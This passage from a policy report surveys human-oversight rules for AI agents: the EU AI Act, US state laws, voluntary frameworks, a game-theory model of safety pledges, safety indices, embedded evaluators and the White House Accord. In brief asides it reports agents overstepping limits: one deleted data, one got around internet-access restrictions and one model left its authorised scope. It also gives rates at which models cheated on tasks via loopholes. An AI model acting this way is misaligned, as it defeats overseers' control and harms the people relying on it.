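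The law leaves open whether a person must be in the loop, how often that person must check the system and how many errors they must catch. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, two competent people must normally verify it separately. No equivalent rule applies to hiring agents, even though a wrong rejection can keep someone out of a job.

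Article 14 covers two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, causal power and epistemic access, fairly well. It is weaker on self-control, because knowing about automation bias does not prevent it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants missed most of the silent defects despite a warning.

After the PocketOS deletion, a provider of a high-risk agent with similar powers could hardly argue that a stop button alone was proportionate to the risk. A regulator or court would still have to decide what else Article 14 required. The technical standards meant to settle such questions in advance are late.

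### Assigning people to oversee it

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An overseer who has the right skills but 400 approval prompts to answer could argue that she lacks support because the company has given her too little time. However, the Act sets no minimum time per decision and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources.

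Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. Banks and insurers subject to EU rules on internal governance meet the monitoring duty by following those rules.

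Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. This matters for oversight because a rejected applicant who knows that software scored her can ask questions that an overworked recruiter may never raise.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. The EU originally set 2 August 2026 as the start for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for systems in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun for Annex III systems.

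Lawmakers postponed the dates because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities and assessment procedures that companies would depend on. The new dates are fixed, so companies cannot count on more time if the standards are late again. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) still gave the same two dates on 3 December 2026.

Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. An employer could start using a screening agent in November 2027 and still have no Article 26 duties the following month. How long the exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change. Developers replace the models behind their agents every few months, and it is unclear whether a new model in an otherwise identical product would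 qualify. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The amendment also softened an existing duty. From February 2025, companies had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", which is easier to satisfy because it does not require a particular level of knowledge. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), published in November, still describes the stricter duty. A company that follows its advice will do more than the law requires, which is probably wise given how little training some overseers receive.

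A new annex lists "Agentic AI" among the codes for organisations that assess high-risk systems. The code describes what such an organisation is qualified to assess and does not add any oversight duty.

### The duties on general-purpose models

The postponement did not affect the separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

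The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

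These requirements do not put a person in charge of an agent's actions at a customer's office. A provider could document its model perfectly while an insurer lets an agent built on that model pay every claim unsupervised. The insurer benefits indirectly from the requirements, since the provider must give information to companies that build products on its model.

Providers can sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they meet their legal duties. A company that does not sign must still meet those duties and show by other means that it does, so the code is voluntary in a narrower sense than a company's own safety pledge.

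The AI Office normally supervises the provider of a finished agent if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the agent and the general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most deployers. In Germany, the authority is usually the Federal Network Agency, but the financial regulator BaFin is responsible for AI used in regulated financial services. That would include the insurer's life-insurance pricing.

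### US state laws

The best-known US state laws on advanced AI apply to only a few developers. Most of the duties in California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law addresses catastrophes, such as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A $7,200 overpayment by a claims agent is far below that threshold.

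New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to large developers. It requires them to publish their safety practices and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. An audit could show whether a developer's monitoring of its own agents works, which outsiders otherwise learn mainly from incident reports. The insurer would learn much less from such an audit about its own claims handlers.

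Two California bills introduced in 2025 address who should check AI systems, but neither would require a deployer to appoint an overseer. SB 813 proposed independent organisations that could certify AI models. Certification would give developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and standards for their conduct.

Employment and privacy rules affect companies that use agents more directly. California's ban on firing decisions made by AI alone applies to the employer, whoever built the software. The state's civil rights regulations, in effect since October 2025, also clarify that discrimination law covers automated decisions in hiring, promotion and other employment matters. Employers must keep the related records for four years. The regulations do not generally require a person to review each decision, but evidence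 of testing for bias can help an employer defend itself.

California's privacy regulations describe in more detail what a reviewer must do. From 1 January 2027, they give people rights when a larger business uses automated technology to replace or substantially replace human judgement in an important decision such as hiring. The business avoids the corresponding duties if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who clicks "accept" on every recommendation would not meet that test. The state would still need evidence of how the recruiter worked, and an approval log alone would not provide it.

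### Voluntary frameworks

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and accountability. Under "Map", an organization establishes what the system is for and whom it could harm. Under "Measure", it tests and tracks the risks, and under "Manage", it decides what to do about them. The insurer could use Govern to name the person responsible for the claims agent, Map to identify the harm of a wrongful refusal, Measure to count the misread invoices its handlers catch, and Manage to decide when to switch the agent off.

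Organisations that adopt the framework are expected to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. They choose the acceptable error rate themselves, and nobody checks whether they have done the work. The framework contains little guidance specific to agents because it predates most current ones. In 2026 NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes work on security and on how an agent proves its identity and authority to other software. Identity and authority matter to human oversight because an approval is of little use if nobody can tell which agent requested it, or on whose behalf.

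ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is more formal. An organisation that adopts it must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct problems. A certificate is evidence that the organisation has a process for finding and fixing weaknesses, but it does not show that a particular agent is safe. Company surveys have not established how many organisations follow either document.

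Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, was written specifically for agents. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and access before use, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and give users the information and training they need. It also recommends human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action, and regular checks that this oversight still works. The recommendation for regular checks fits the experimental evidence better than anything in Article 14, but it is voluntary.

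### How a voluntary standard gains force

Legislators can reward compliance through a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies that meet certain conditions. Texas has one in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's framework for generative AI or a comparable one. A company can still choose to follow neither, but it then gives up a possible defence. Companies may also collect documents that satisfy the defence without making human reviewers any better at their jobs.

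When a contract requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a supplier that lets it lapse may owe damages or lose the business. Buyers can also demand terms that no standard contains, such as a detailed activity log or a way to stop one agent without stopping all of them. Large customers have the most power to do this. A small insurer will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

A voluntary standard can matter in a negligence case even if no contract mentions it. Someone harmed by an agent may sue the deployer for failing to take reasonable care, and a court may treat a well-known standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. But following common practice is not a complete defence. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), cargo sank in a storm after two tugs without working radios missed the weather reports. The tugs' owner lost the lawsuit, even though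 most tugs at the time did not carry radios. A company could lose a case after an agent deleted its customers' records, even if its competitors gave their agents the same access. The claimant would still have to show that the missing safeguard caused the loss.

The EU AI Act's presumption of compliance applies only to European standards that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create that presumption by itself.

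### Binding rules in finance and medicine

Some industries have more specific rules than those in the AI Act. Under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, investment firms that use algorithms to trade must monitor them in real time. Their systems must produce alerts within five seconds of a relevant event, and the firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. The regulation predates current AI agents but covers any algorithm that decides on orders with little or no human involvement. It combines human monitoring with automatic limits on orders, since a person cannot approve each trade when trades take milliseconds.

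Since 1 January 2025, California's SB 1120 has allowed only a physician or another competent, licensed health professional to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. A health insurer may use an agent to collect the records and even recommend a refusal, but the professional must consider the patient's own circumstances. The professional could still agree too readily with the agent, but the law makes clear who must decide, which a general duty to "oversee" the system would not.

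### The UK and China

The UK has no general AI statute. Regulators apply existing laws, such as those on data protection, equality and financial services, so the duty to supervise an agent depends on what it does. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave companies more freedom to automate significant decisions. Since February 2026, they may usually do so if they inform the people affected and let them challenge the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. The Act treats a decision as fully automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a company cannot avoid these duties by having someone approve decisions without considering them.

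China has several binding measures on AI. The most relevant to an agent's decisions is Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights or interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. The article does not require anyone to watch the agent while it works. Both countries therefore rely heavily on the affected person to notice a problem and complain.

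### The main instruments compared

The table is current as of early December 2026. It leaves out developers' own pledges, such as frontier safety frameworks and the White House Accord.

| Instrument | Who is bound | Human oversight required | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Design for effective oversight; competent overseers with authority and support | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
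| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers | None for an agent's individual actions | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Organisations that decide about people | Limits on solely automated significant decisions; human intervention where these are allowed | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | In force |
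| California SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | None for a customer's use of an agent | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | None for a customer's use of an agent | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Larger businesses that make significant decisions about people | No general duty to review; proper human involvement takes a decision outside the rules | Fines for each violation | Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 |
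| California SB 1120 | Health plans and health insurers | A licensed professional decides on medical necessity | Administrative penalties; wilful violations by health plans can be crimes | In force |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | Investment firms | Real-time monitoring and a way to cancel all orders | National fines | In force |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Organisations that decide about people | Human intervention on request after a significant automated decision | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | In force |
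| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Organisations that process personal information | A right to refuse solely automated decisions with major effects | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover in serious cases | In force |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to it | Documented oversight processes | None of its own | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that seek certification | Assigned responsibilities and regular audits | Loss of the certificate | Voluntary |
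| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Nobody | Approval at significant points and checks on whether oversight works | None of its own | Voluntary |

The binding rules that apply to deployers today mostly concern particular decisions about people. An agent that edits files, orders supplies or deletes a company's own database may fall outside all of them, in which case the company decides how to supervise it, subject to its contracts.

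### Screening job applicants in four places

Suppose the insurer is hiring in Dublin, Los Angeles, London and Singapore. Its AI agent reads and scores each application, rejects the lower-scoring half and books interviews for the rest.

The EU's AI Act does not yet require anyone to oversee this agent, but the GDPR restricts it. Applicants have a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice found that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to an applicant's score.

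The safest course is therefore for a recruiter with the authority to disagree with the score to consider each application before the company rejects it. If 500 people are in the lower half, spending two minutes on each takes almost 17 hours. The company can skip this step only under an exception, such as the applicant's explicit consent, and a person must then be available to review the decision. If the agent interviews applicants by chat, the company must also tell them that they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

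From 2 December 2027, Article 26 will also require the company to assign a trained overseer, keep logs and notify applicants. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists ranking and scoring applicants as high-risk, even when recruiters can override the result. Scheduling interviews alone is exempt, but this agent uses its scores to decide whom to invite, so the company could hardly treat its scheduling as separate. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI implications for the workplace* warns that the rules may directly bind even a company based in the US or UK if it assesses candidates in the EU.

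In California, no general rule currently requires a person to review each rejection. The company must still make sure that the agent does not discriminate, keep its records and accommodate disabled applicants, so someone must be able to change the process for a person who cannot complete it. The ban on AI-only firing does not help applicants, because they are not yet employees. From 1 January 2027, if the state's privacy rules cover the company, it must either involve a recruiter who meets the rules' test or give applicants the required notices and rights. Some hiring uses are exempt from the right to opt out.

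In the United Kingdom, the agent may reject applicants by itself if it does not rely on sensitive data. The company must tell applicants about the automated decision, let them contest it and have a person ready to intervene who has the authority to reverse a rejection. The company must also prevent unlawful discrimination and make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants, which may mean taking someone out of the automated process.

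**Singapore.** No law requires a person to review the rejections. The framework for agentic AI advises the company to have someone review them at the point of rejection and to check how well that person does the job. Data protection law still governs how the company collects and uses applicants' information, and government guidelines call for hiring on merit. Parliament passed a Workplace Fairness Act in 2025 that will prohibit several kinds of discrimination in hiring, though it is not yet in force.

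The company could use one procedure everywhere by having a recruiter read every application the agent marks for rejection. That would satisfy the strictest of today's review rules, provided she exercises her own judgement. None of the four places requires the company to measure how many wrong rejections she catches, but it could do so by giving some strong applications low scores and adding them to her pile.

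## Whether companies keep their voluntary commitments

Where no law requires supervision, each company decides how much to spend on it, and a competitor that spends less can charge less or release its product sooner. A simple game theory model helps show when companies are likely to keep a promise to be careful.

### Why carelessness can pay

Suppose two companies, A and B, sell competing agents, and each must decide whether to pay for careful oversight. The table uses invented figures for their profits.

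| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 2, B earns 8 |
| A is careless | A earns 8, B earns 2 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If company B is careful, company A earns 8 by being careless and 6 by being careful. If B is careless, A earns 3 by being careless and 2 by being careful. A earns more by being careless in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both are careless and earn 3 each, when they could have earned 6 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A joint promise to be careful doesn't change these payoffs, so each company still has a reason to break it.

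If a careless company can expect to lose 3, for example because it has a 10% chance of losing 30, it earns 5 against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. A careful company still earns 6 and 2, so each company does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. The same is true for any expected penalty above 2, because carelessness never gains a company more than 2 before the penalty. If the expected penalty is between 1 and 2, a company does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one would be careful and the other would not.

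The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the loss. If the chance were 1% instead of 10%, the loss would have to be 300 to have the same effect. Poor supervision of agents is often hard to detect.

Companies that compete for years can also punish each other for breaking the promise. If A breaks it, B can stop being careful too. A then gains 2 in the first year and loses 3 in every later year, so it should keep its promise if it values next year's profit at least 40% as highly as this year's. But the threat works only if B can see what A is doing, and companies rarely know how thoroughly a rival reads its agents' logs.

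The model may be too pessimistic, because careful oversight could prevent enough expensive mistakes to pay for itself, in which case there would be no dilemma. Company surveys report better results from stronger controls, but they are too weak to settle whether oversight pays for itself.

### Where the penalty could come from

A lawsuit is the most direct possible penalty for carelessness. California sued OpenAI in mid-November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A court may take years to rule on these allegations, but a large enough award could outweigh the savings from carelessness.

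Customers could refuse to buy from careless developers, and liability insurers could charge those developers more. Both need to tell careful developers from careless ones, which is difficult when developers have disclosed no internal safety results for most of the products in the AI Agent Index.

Companies can benefit from a reputation for care, which has the same effect in the model as a penalty for carelessness. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. In a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. Zvi likes the idea but suspects that some applicants name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic.

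The threat of legislation can also change companies' behaviour, because they may hope that good conduct will make a law unnecessary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier AI in the US Congress as of early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside companies and allow officials to require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Developers may not consider it much of a threat yet, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months and it has just one Republican backer.

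### Two industries that policed themselves

The American chemical industry launched a scheme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's trade association had to adopt codes on pollution and plant safety. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions that members and other chemical companies reported to the US government, and found that members improved more slowly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later found that members' plants raised their pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the scheme.

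The title of King and Lenox's paper indicates that Responsible Care had no explicit sanctions. A company could benefit from the scheme's good reputation while doing little, so joining did not change its incentives. The association later required members to be certified by outside auditors.

Nuclear operators had more success. US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit plants, watch the operators at work and grade each plant. Chief executives learn at private meetings how their plants compare with others, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) credits INPO with substantially improving safety. The title refers to the utilities' belief that one more serious accident could turn the public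 against all of them.

Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the federal regulator shut it down in 1987, after operators were found to have been sleeping in the control room. INPO then wrote to the company's board, and senior managers left. The regulator also tightened its own rules in the 1980s, so it is hard to say how much of the industry's improvement was due to INPO.

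As with nuclear operators, a disaster at one AI developer could bring strict regulation for all. But most American utilities had local monopolies at the time and could not win customers by cutting corners, whereas AI developers compete for customers, staff and investors. An AI scheme would probably need stronger penalties than INPO's to achieve as much.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine others joined over the following year. They agreed, among other things, to have their models tested before release, to label AI-generated content and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) finds that the wording was often too vague to show what a company had to do, and that nobody set up a way to monitor whether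 companies complied.

Sixteen companies made more specific commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, that defined the risks it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the intolerable level. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes developers' joint commitments as covering safety assessments, capability thresholds, release decisions and risk mitigation.

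A frontier safety framework usually consists of conditional promises. A developer might say that if tests show a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, it will restrict access and strengthen security before releasing the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of experts, counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Some companies that signed the commitments in Seoul did not fully meet them. Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, still had no published framework in June 2026.

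The report also finds that most risk management initiatives remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to legally require some practices. It describes limited evidence on how well risk management works in the real world. An earlier update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), explains that developers lack clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable or which safeguards a given capability requires. A company could therefore follow its framework fully and still release a dangerous model, because it chose the risk threshold itself.

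These frameworks also concern catastrophes, so keeping them would not prevent everyday errors such as overpaid insurance claims.

### What the independent scorings measure

Three research projects have scored companies on their conduct or openness. The study of the White House pledges turned them into scoring criteria and gave each company points for what it had publicly shown it was doing. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places, each with at least 60%.

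The researchers relied on public information, so a low score can mean either that a company broke its promise or that it kept it without saying so publicly. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, but some may have had good security that they preferred not to describe to potential thieves. The researchers say it remains highly uncertain what companies have done to fulfil the pledges.

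The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader, covering nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gathered public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall results and three of the six areas.

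| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
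| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" means plans for preventing a catastrophe that could threaten all of humanity. Four of the eight companies that also appeared in the previous edition (December 2025) received a lower overall grade this time, and only Meta received a higher one.

Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and many others depend on policies that companies have published. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades assess company governance, not how models perform in use. That is largely right, although the experts also considered benchmark results and reported harms. The grades reflect the judgements of seven people with private weightings, so they are useful for comparing companies roughly, but a gap as small as the one between Z.ai and Alibaba means little.

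*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures only disclosure. The researchers scored 13 developers out of 100, and the average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM received 95, while xAI and Midjourney each received 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31. The drop in the average exaggerates the change because the researchers revised their indicators and added companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, with little sign of an industry-wide incentive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that developers selling only to other businesses disclosed considerably more than the rest, perhaps because business customers ask for the information. However, there were only four such developers.

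Companies disclosed especially little about how people use their models after release and what effects that use has, so none of the three scorings can show whether anyone supervises the agents built on those models.

A newer tracker, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, tests how models behave as agents on 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole in its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the most resistant to prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Such large differences within one company suggest that a company-wide grade is a poor guide to a particular agent. The tracker measures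 conduct better than the other three do, but it tests models in scenarios without the permissions, deadlines and human reviewers they would have at an insurer.

### Weaker pledges and real pauses in 2026

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. It dropped that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

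The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a lasting alternative.

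The model would predict this change. A company that pauses alone gets a payoff of 2 while its careless rival gets 8, so it has good reason to make its promise conditional. A conditional promise may also be more honest than one the company would break under pressure. But it offers no protection in a close race, when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work later in the year. In August OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the company was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which had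 not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Shelving a model close to release is stronger evidence of restraint than publishing a policy, because it costs money. The delay was fairly short, though. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, less than eight weeks after the news about its predecessor. Both companies also acted after incidents that exposed them to bad publicity, investigations and possible lawsuits. They may have paused out of genuine concern or because the expected penalty had risen. If the penalty was the reason, they may be less willing to pause once public attention fades.

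According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the personal blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic announced a further delay on 30 November, moving the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. The company also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, with an exception for safety work. The blog objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can verify the new one. It also notes that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its filing for a stock market listing. False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, which makes the voluntary announcement more believable.

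### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Such evaluators could make careless conduct easier to detect, which in the model raises the expected penalty.

Anthropic acted within five weeks. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems by 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms. The table compares the best-documented arrangement at each company.

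| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six employees | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
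| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Response to redactions | METR can dispute them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval to publish. Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture, directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with a lab should assess it.

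OpenAI has not given its assessors what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The team can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. These rules could discourage conversations in which an employee would mention a problem that management had missed.

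OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledged the narrower scope in its announcement.

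Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, but the dismissals might still make other researchers reluctant to answer assessors' questions.

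Outside researchers would face practical limits even with generous access. Those who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site over three visits and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who says it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the test settings.

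The assessments at OpenAI focus on models during training and internal use. They could reveal whether the company monitors its own agents properly, but they won't cover how its customers supervise agents.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

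- Technical and operational controls that monitor models and prevent them from gaining unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports and oversees the rest.

Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the accord does not specify how auditors should test the controls or appoint a common auditor. Each company can therefore pick its own auditor and negotiate the terms. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although she runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements for auditors.

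The government then created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. It told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The force's head, Jay Clayton, may also let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Such a body could resemble INPO if it inspected its members and could penalise them for poor results. Without those powers, it would be closer to the early Responsible Care programme.

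For two months the accord had no deadlines. On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for introducing their controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same date.

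As of early December 2026, it is too soon to say whether the companies have kept the accord. OpenAI says its agreements with assessors support its commitments, and Anthropic already has METR on site, so both have made progress on the third layer. The dates improve on the 2023 pledges because outsiders can check in January whether each company has named an auditor. Judging whether the auditor had enough access will be harder, and the agreed milestones don't include publishing the auditors' findings.

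### The case for voluntary measures and the case against

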